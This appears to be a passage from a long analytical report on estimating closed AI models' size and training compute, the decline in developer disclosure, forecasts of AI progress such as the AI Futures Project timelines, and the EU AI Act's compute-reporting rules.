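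Some of the questions were also flawed. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or paired with a wrong answer, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. The flagged questions were concentrated in the difficult levels, which distinguish the largest models from one another.

The estimates for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning show how much each change mattered. (The figure of 9.7 trillion was for the version with reasoning.)

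| Scoring | Estimated size of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| April version, with the floor | 8.8 trillion |
| Floor removed | 1.9 trillion |
| Floor and flagged questions removed | 1.5 trillion |
| April data, no penalty for wrong answers | 7.6 trillion |
| Revised version of July 2026, no penalty | 4.7 trillion |

The corrected estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters has a 90 per cent interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan did not present 1.5 trillion as the right answer, and there is reason to doubt it. Removing the floor made the code match the paper, but it also made the formula fit the open models less well. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open model with about 1 trillion parameters, was 3.1 trillion before the corrections and 0.68 trillion after them.

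Li accepted the criticism and published estimates under ten combinations of scoring rule and reference models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He had chosen his original rule because it fitted the open models well, but rules that fitted almost equally well gave 3.1 and 8.3 trillion. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

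In the July revision, Li removed 89 faulty questions, used 93 open models and gave GPT-5.5 a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. He also dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. This removes one arbitrary choice but biases the estimates against cautious models, because a refusal now counts the same as not knowing the answer. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

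GPT-4 provides a rough check because its size leaked. Its score of 68.6 per cent on the revised test corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, a third of the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion, which is barely inside the interval.

Sturgeon and Chan found all this in eight to ten hours each because the code and questions were public. Besiroglu's team first had to recover DeepMind's data from a chart.

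### Remembering famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) avoids the problem of faulty questions by using texts that nearly every developer trains on. Nikolić showed each model fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 such texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models memorize more of the text, so they predict the next word correctly more often.

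He estimated the unknown model's size from the results in two ways. First, he fitted a curve to 19 dense open models. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two, so he halved the curve's estimate to get a lower bound. Second, he tested statistically whether the unknown model had memorized more than a dense model of known size. If it had, he took the known size as a lower bound. The published figure is the higher of the two bounds.

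The lower bounds were correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tried, but they ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. For one model with 176 billion parameters, the curve gave an estimate of 302 billion, which became a valid lower bound only when halved to 151 billion.

Nikolić reports at least 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Both figures are lower bounds, so they are compatible with Li's much larger estimates. They are also weak evidence of how two companies' models compare in size. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same bound of 111 billion. But four open models in his test also have that bound, and their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so OpenAI's three models could differ as much.

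The method depends on developers not trying to defeat it. If a company trained its model not to reproduce classic books, perhaps to avoid copyright disputes, the model would look smaller than it is.

### Price, speed and tokenizers

The older way to estimate a model's size uses its price and speed, since larger models tend to be slower and more expensive. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, Epoch AI put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters because it produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* guessed about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming Anthropic charged a large markup, and called such figures "rather uncertain".

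*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti) compared the prices and sizes of models with known parameter counts and found that price tends to rise with size. But this relationship changes over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributed the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Competition and hardware can make a model cheaper without making it smaller, so a formula fitted to one year's prices will tend to underestimate model sizes the next year.

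Li puts the uncertainty of price-and-speed estimates at a factor of two or more. His own interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so his test is no more precise than the method it was meant to replace. For GPT-4o, his first version gave 720 billion parameters and his revised formula gives about 390 billion. Epoch AI estimates 200 billion, and Nikolić gives a minimum of 111 billion. The methods may disagree partly because speed depends heavily on how many parameters are active for each token, while the number of facts a model stores depends more on the total.

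Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give some information about training data. A developer usually builds one by starting with small pieces of text and repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample. The order of these joins reflects what was common in the sample. For example, if runs of spaces are joined early, the sample probably contained a lot of indented computer code. Many developers publish the ordered list of joins. *Data Mixture Inference* describes how to estimate the proportions of languages and sources from this list, and in controlled tests the method recovered known mixtures precisely.

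*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that non-English text made up 39 per cent of the data used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer, and that code made up about 60 per cent for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published these proportions. But a developer can train the model itself on a different mixture, or reuse another developer's tokenizer. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, so part of its vocabulary reflects text that OpenAI chose. An evaluator could take the result as a hint that a model had seen a lot of code, but not as a measure of how much.

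### From size to training compute

Forecasters and regulators mostly want to know training compute, and the formula C ≈ 6ND requires the number of active parameters, not the total. The tests of memory measure the total better than the active number. Among open mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters 41 per cent. Sturgeon and Chan thought this overstated the difference, because the active counts of those models fall within a narrow range.

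GPT-5.5 shows what this means for an estimate of compute. Suppose first that an outsider somehow knew that 10 per cent of its parameters were active, that OpenAI trained it on 30 trillion tokens and that reinforcement learning added nothing. The corrected interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion total parameters then gives between

6 × (2.6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

and

6 × (8.3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

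which is a 32-fold range from the uncertainty in size alone.

Suppose OpenAI instead confirmed that GPT-5.5 has exactly 1.5 trillion parameters in total and disclosed nothing else. Six of the open models that Nikolić tested have both their active and total parameter counts in their names, and their active shares range from 3 billion out of 80 billion to 47 billion out of 300 billion. At those shares, GPT-5.5 would have between 56 and 235 billion active parameters. The estimate for the number of tokens could range from 13 trillion, the leaked figure for GPT-4, to 40 trillion, which Meta disclosed for Llama 4 Scout. Reinforcement learning could add between 10 and 200 per cent, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-5.

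| What the outsider knows | Lowest compute | Highest compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the total size | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 32 |
| Only the total size | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 35 |
| None of the four inputs exactly | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,100 |

An outsider who learned the exact total size would therefore still be about as uncertain as someone who knew everything except the total size. The extremes in the last row are unlikely, since all four inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Price and speed could narrow the range of estimates for active parameters, but none of these methods measures how many tokens OpenAI used or how much reinforcement learning it did.

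## The public record of training compute and the forecasts built on it

Public databases collect outsiders' estimates of training compute, and forecasters fit trends to these estimates. Developers now disclose fewer of the underlying figures than they did in 2024. This matters less for forecasts that need only a series of test scores than for those that have to separate the improvement due to more computing power from the improvement due to better methods.

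### Three years of disclosure scores

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the best-known measure of disclosure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company gets a point for each of 100 items that it discloses adequately about its main model, from training data to usage policies. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues reported an average of 40.69 for 2025.

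The three averages aren't strictly comparable. For 2025, Wan's team wrote 55 new items, reworked another 36 and left only nine unchanged. Many of the new versions are stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it deliberately trained for. The set of companies also changed each year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* qualifies the fall in the average by noting that the criteria changed, though it also reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

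The researchers also changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for public documents themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies used these to release facts they had never published. According to the project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to report in 2024 but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Part of the rise and fall in scores therefore reflects how many companies agreed to report. The fall is still real, because outsiders lose information when a company stops reporting. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025, and only IBM and Writer improved. No 2026 edition appears to have come out yet.

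The questions about compute changed less than most of the others. Companies earned an average of 26 per cent of the points for compute in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it.

In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as Chinchilla's, along with its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it reported none of these, and this was not because of the new criteria. It still came third overall with 66 points, so a forecaster can't tell from a company's total score whether it disclosed its training compute.

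Ul Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying the same 24 criteria to every open release in their study. They compared 24 pairs of successive releases from ten model families. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. In total, developers stopped meeting a criterion 38 times and started meeting one 28 times. For the compute criteria, they stopped ten times and started six times. Olmo 3, one of the most open releases, gained a point for describing its hardware and lost one for its final training compute.

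These losses do less harm than a loss like AI21's would at a closed developer, because outsiders can usually calculate an open model's compute from its parameter count and number of training tokens. But they show that developers can come to disclose less even when they have little to hide.

### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

When a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI estimates it in one of three ways. It prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, which for most language models means using the 6ND rule (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens).

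If those details are missing, it works from the hardware, as it did for GPT-4.5. OpenAI wrote, for example, that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took about 2,500 days of work on Nvidia's V100 chips. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used that precision and 30 per cent utilisation, which gives

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

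With 50 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so this assumption matters fairly little. Other assumptions matter more, such as arithmetic precision, which the developers didn't report for a medical model called MedBERT and which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The third way to estimate training compute uses benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects models whose training compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it finds the model's score on the curve and reads off the compute. Combining estimates from many benchmarks makes the result steadier. Epoch AI also checks the result against whatever it knows about the developer's chips.

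An estimate made this way can't help anyone test how compute affects scores. If the fitted curve is S = f(C), the procedure sets the unknown compute to

Ĉ = f⁻¹(S)

and the new point lies exactly on the curve by construction. Adding 20 such points to a chart would make the relationship between compute and scores look much tighter without adding any evidence for it.

The procedure also hides improvements in efficiency. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and methods three times as efficient as those used for the models on the curve. Its model would score like one of those models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the database would record that higher figure. A researcher who used the database to measure progress in training methods would find none. Epoch AI reduces the error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but to do so it has to guess how efficient the closed model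 is. It labels these estimates so that researchers can leave them out of such analyses.

Each database entry has a confidence grade for the least certain of its figures for compute, parameters and data. The table's last column compares the possible error with the growth of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010.

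| Grade | 90 per cent interval | Equivalent growth, at 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 9 months |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 18 months |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 27 months |

A Speculative figure for a new model could therefore be off by more than two years' growth in either direction. This is tolerable for a chart that covers 15 years and hundreds of models, since independent errors partly cancel out. But if Epoch AI assumed too little reinforcement learning for one reasoning model, it probably made the same mistake for the others, and those errors would not cancel out.

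### Compute and ability for the same models

A forecaster needs compute and ability figures for the same models to learn how ability grows with compute. Costa set out to build such a forecast but found too few models with both figures, so he published an audit of the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 systems and runs to 12 August 2026. His main measure of ability was the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts.

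| Figures available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

Some closed systems, including all those released in 2026, had no compute estimate. Costa could draw a line through the seven systems with both figures, but he doesn't treat it as a scaling law. The seven come from a narrow period, and the line can't show whether compute, better methods, better data or a change in testing produced the gains.

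He chose the systems partly because they suited the analysis he had planned, and he lists four known systems that he left out. The percentages therefore describe his sample, not the industry. The count of seven pairs of compute and time-horizon figures depends heavily on which systems he chose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data to compare open and closed models, and it gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for the open models' time horizons. Some open models therefore have published time horizons, and combining these with the models' compute would produce more than seven pairs, though it wouldn't add any closed models from 2026. The closed 2026 systems in the sample have no public estimates, whether or not the sample is representative.

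Costa's audit also shows a risk in forecasting without compute. Of the 71 quantitative results in his record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so if METR's tasks favour some kind of model, nearly three quarters of the evidence shares that bias.

METR has also revised its test. Costa compared seven systems that were tested on both versions and found wider gaps between models on the new one. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206 (95 per cent interval 1.021 to 1.390). If one model's time horizon was four times another's on the old version, it would be about 5.3 times the other's on the new version. A trend that doubled every 210 days on the old test would likewise appear to double every 174 days on the new one, with no change in the models. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent change in scale would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

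### What one wrong figure does to a trend

Missing compute figures do the most damage to estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers can't observe it directly. They compare models of equal ability and calculate

yearly improvement = (C_early / C_late)^(1/t)

where C_early and C_late are the compute used by the earlier and later models, and t is the number of years between them.

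Suppose one model reached a certain score in 2024 with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another reached the same score in 2026 with an estimated 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed fell ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. If the 2026 estimate is ten times too low and the true figure was 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed rose by about 5% a year, which means that methods got slightly worse. If the estimate is ten times too high and the true figure was 10^23 FLOP, the compute needed fell 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year.

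| Error in the later figure | Models two years apart | Models four years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.7 to 5.2 times a year | 2.3 to 3.9 times a year |
| Factor of 10 | 0.95 to 9.5 times a year | 1.7 to 5.3 times a year |
| Factor of 31 | 0.5 to 17 times a year | 1.3 to 7.1 times a year |

Errors in compute estimates distort the measured rate of progress less when the models being compared are further apart in time. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence that methods have improved over the past decade. They can say much less about whether progress has sped up since 2024, because the recent figures are the least reliable.

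Published estimates differ by about this much. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3 times a year for pretraining progress, and of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process. Another study put pretraining progress at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but the team says the main weakness of the data is that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

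The difference matters for a question with large consequences, which is whether AI systems are now improving AI research fast enough to keep accelerating it without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this, which in simplified form is

(g_A / g_R) × r × 6.5 > 1

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and r is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Growth rates are expressed as natural logarithms, so tripling every year is ln 3. The 6.5 comes from the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute, so it depends on the same public record.

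The team assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the first term equal to 1. The condition then holds if r is above about 15 per cent. To estimate r, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index since coding agents appeared, so r is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent. Since this is below the threshold, they concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough.

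With the other published values for g_A, and everything else unchanged, the threshold moves as follows.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | 13 per cent |
| 10 times | 7 per cent |

The 9 per cent estimate would pass the test at 10 times a year but fail below about 7 times a year, so two published estimates of the same quantity give opposite answers. Better compute figures alone wouldn't settle the matter, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their gains. If AI had only doubled their productivity, r would be about 4 per cent, which would fail the test even at the highest estimate of progress.

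The paper includes a list of figures that companies could measure and, in the team's view, share publicly.

| Subject | What outsiders have | What the team asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scarce figures since 2024 | Compute for new models, including post-training |
| Experiments | An estimate that they took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Spending by area and over time |
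| AI used in research | No spending figures | Spending on it by area and over time |
| Staff | Total numbers, growing two to three times a year | Researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Research budgets | Estimates for several companies from public filings | Yearly totals, with a price index |

Companies sometimes disclose how fast a quantity is growing but not how large it is. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could now be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything. Cunningham's team had to assume it was still small.

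### Forecasting without compute figures

Many forecasters would say they can do without these figures, and they have a good case. Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, so a forecaster who cares about abilities can measure them directly and extend the trend.

Time horizons are the most popular choice. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate but had not included the very large jumps he had thought possible. His comparison required no estimate of GPT-5's compute.

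Forecasters can also check one measure of ability against another. Mozilla's analysis of METR data puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, while Epoch AI gets four months from its capabilities index. That agreement is more useful than a compute total to someone planning for an ability to appear in freely available models.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a more formal method, which they called observational scaling laws because it uses existing models instead of new training runs. They studied about 100 public models and found that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences in their benchmark scores. These factors let them predict how well a model such as GPT-4 would perform as an agent from its results on simpler tests. The method can relate one ability to another without any compute figures. Predicting how well a company's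 next model will perform from its planned compute is harder, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, and measuring that efficiency requires knowing how much compute their earlier models used.

Forecasters can also follow physical and financial evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Chip sales and data centres limit what companies can do, and no company can hide a shortage of chips for long. However, any one model uses far less compute than that limit. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute.

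Company accounts leave a similar gap. Wan and colleagues found only two developers that disclosed what their models cost. IBM spent $2 million of a $10 million total on the final pretraining run, while Writer appears from its figures to have spent about 80 per cent of its total on final training. An outsider who knew only a company's total spending would misjudge the cost of its final run by a factor of four if they applied IBM's share to a company like Writer, or the reverse.

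Errors in compute figures may matter less than the earlier calculation suggests. Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Suppose that matching the leading 2026 model with 2024 methods would take 182 times the compute used to train the leading 2024 model. A forecaster might attribute this to 20 times more compute and methods about nine times more efficient. If the 2026 compute figure is ten times too high, the true split is 2 times more compute and methods about 90 times more efficient. The product is still 182, so a forecaster who only extends the overall trend gets the same forecast.

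The split between training compute and methods matters when one of them changes pace. If a shortage of power or money stopped the growth of training compute, the first forecaster would expect effective compute to keep growing threefold a year, and the second would expect about 9.5-fold. They would disagree just as widely about the effect of a policy that limited compute, and they would also disagree about the effect of automated research, which would speed up the discovery of methods but would not by itself produce more chips. They can't settle these disagreements with test scores or time horizons, because both already accept the same scores.

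Some forecasts based on public scores also use effective compute in their calculations. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, originally used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the time horizons set how much effective compute this would take. It lists two large weaknesses in this method: nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to such a system, and people disagree strongly about how time horizons will grow with effective compute.

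The group wanted a better public measure, so in August 2026 it added company revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The group prefers coding uplift to its other methods, but outsiders can't measure it themselves because the work happens inside the companies. They have to rely on surveys and the companies' own reports.

### The November 2026 forecast

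The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts can be used to test how well public evidence supports predictions of AI progress. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. In the spring, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for the coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the dates only slightly.

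The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. Until then, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and he had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

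| Input | Value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pace in the *AI 2027* scenario | Month-by-month predictions | Public |
| Anthropic's progress compared with its historical rate | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | METR's estimate for one company |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | "perhaps ≈80%" | METR's guess |
| No substantial deliberate slowdown | Assumed | The forecasters' condition |

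METR's numbers were public, but they concerned the internal pace of Anthropic, which had earned no points for compute disclosure in the 2025 index. The group combined them to get an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which it placed five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The calculation appears to be 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 (1.3^0.8) at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 (3^0.8) at the high end, so AI might be adding anywhere from about 20 to 140 per cent to Anthropic's pace.

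That range is wide for the kind of extrapolation the group had described in August. For coding uplift, the method subtracts 1 from the speed-up and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. With METR's range, the remainder would be between 0.23 and 1.41, a sixfold difference, or more than two and a half doublings.

Public evidence on chips can narrow this a little if we assume that METR's "progress" means growth in effective compute, and that the historical rate was 13.5 times a year (4.5 times more compute, multiplied by methods three times better). Doubling the pace means squaring that rate, to about 182 times a year. If methods were still improving only threefold, Anthropic's training compute would have to grow about 61-fold in a year. That is very hard to believe when world computing capacity is growing 3.3 times a year, so something other than compute must have sped up.

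At the low end of METR's range, however, AI need not have contributed anything. A pace 1.3 times the historical rate means about 29-fold growth a year, which Anthropic could reach with threefold better methods and 9.8 times more training compute. A company could get roughly that much more compute by tripling its chips and using three times as large a share of them for the final run. An outsider who knew the compute behind Anthropic's last few models could tell whether its training compute had grown that much.

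The compute totals alone would not verify the 80 per cent, since Anthropic might also have hired more researchers or run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures on both, among others. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the November post quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their forecast is more vulnerable to errors in METR's two numbers, which moved it by more than a year even though the public measures, when last graded, still showed progress running behind the scenario.

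## The European Union: compulsory disclosure to a regulator

The European Commission can require OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose their compute totals, which forecasters can only request. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's AI Office enforces that chapter. The office can obtain precise figures that no forecaster has, but it must keep most of them confidential, and developers don't routinely have to hand over their scaling fits.

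### Why the trigger is training compute

The Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. They have to evaluate each model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission therefore needs to identify these models, preferably before they exist. Training compute helps with this because developers can work it out in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate, though they call it an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

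The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Only a handful of companies were developing such models when the Commission explained this threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

To apply the threshold, the AI Office needs to know each developer's total compute early and needs all developers to count it in the same way. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their total before the main pretraining run starts, so the notice can arrive months before the model is released. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures,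 such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer estimated it.

These duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trained a large model only for its own research might therefore argue that it did not have to notify the regulator.

### What counts towards the total

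The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even text the developer generated and then discarded. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research that only informed their staff.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the text came from another model of the same size, which wrote 10 trillion tokens, and the developer kept a tenth of them. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, so the writing took

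2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

and the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the synthetic text had been publicly accessible, the developer could have left out the compute used to write it and stayed below.

These rules settle Epoch AI's question about how to count training text written by a larger model. In the EU, the developer counts the compute used to generate the text but not the compute used to train the larger model. This is easier to calculate, but it lets a distilled model have advanced abilities and a low official compute total.

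*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily track their exact training compute. The guidelines allow for this by accepting an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported figure, and they let developers use either the chip-based calculation or the 6ND rule. The margin matters only near the threshold, where a developer whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith and not notify anyone.

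### Who sees which figures

Developers must also keep technical documentation on every general-purpose model. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists the required contents. These include the number of parameters, the amount and origin of the training data, the training compute, the training time and the energy used. Open-source models are exempt under certain conditions unless they pose systemic risk.

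The Act doesn't say how precise these figures must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily sign to help demonstrate compliance, specifies this in a *Model Documentation Form*. The level of detail required depends on who will read the information.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
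|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | A range in months | Nothing |
| Types of data source | Categories | Categories | Categories |
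| How the developer obtained and selected data | Description | Description | Nothing |

Companies that build products on a model should receive the information meant for them without having to ask. The highest range for parameter count is "more than 1 trillion", which would cover both GPT-4 at its leaked size and a model ten times larger.

The AI Office and national authorities see the parts of the documentation meant for them only if the AI Office requests them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary at the time. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, so officials can consult it after an incident.

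The public has no right to any of these figures, but developers must publish a summary of their training content, organised by categories such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The AI Office has published a template for the summary, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had provided only sketchy information or none.

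Officials who receive confidential figures must protect trade secrets and keep the information secure. These duties address much of the commercial case for secrecy, though the figures could still be stolen.

For a single model, the form would give the AI Office most of what outsiders have tried to infer from prices and obscure facts. It has no field for active parameters, but the AI Office could estimate them from the compute reported for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. If that compute were 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP, dividing it by twice the number of tokens would give about 280 billion active parameters.

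### Fits, forecasts and logs

Neither Annex XI nor the form mentions scaling fits or training logs. The form describes the finished model, but a scaling fit comes mostly from small experimental runs done before that model is trained. With forms for several models from one developer, officials could plot test scores against compute, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods, because the form has no field for the final loss or the results of the smaller runs.

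The form also gives little information about the data mixture. It has space for about 200 words on the data's scope and main characteristics, such as subject, language and region, but developers don't have to say what share is code or biology papers. Evaluators could use those figures to decide what to test.

Scaling results appear once in the guidelines. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties. The developer has the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses". The Commission strongly advises adding the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. A company at the frontier has no reason to make this argument because it has no hope of winning, so the Commission will mostly receive scaling results from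 companies that are behind.

The Code does provide for one kind of forecast, a developer's estimate of when its models will reach a higher level of risk. Under the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories whose models pose systemic risk give the AI Office a framework for managing that risk and a report on each model, covering its risk assessment and, in general terms, how they built it. METR (2025) published an example framework with a section on "estimated timelines to higher tiers". Such an estimate gives the AI Office some warning of coming abilities, but it doesn't reveal the planned compute or the scaling curve behind it, so officials would struggle to judge whether the date was reasonable.

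The AI Office could ask for more. Annex XI covers "other relevant details related to the training", and signatories have agreed to supply any additional information that the AI Office needs for its tasks. Officials could argue that they need a developer's scaling fit to check its risk assessment, or its training log to check its compute total, though no public account shows that they have tried.

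### The position in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

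Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign, PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta still has to obey the Act, and under the guidelines, companies outside the Code may get more requests for information.

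The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the Act but kept the compute threshold and the duty to notify. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as August 2028 for those built into regulated products and December 2027 for the rest.

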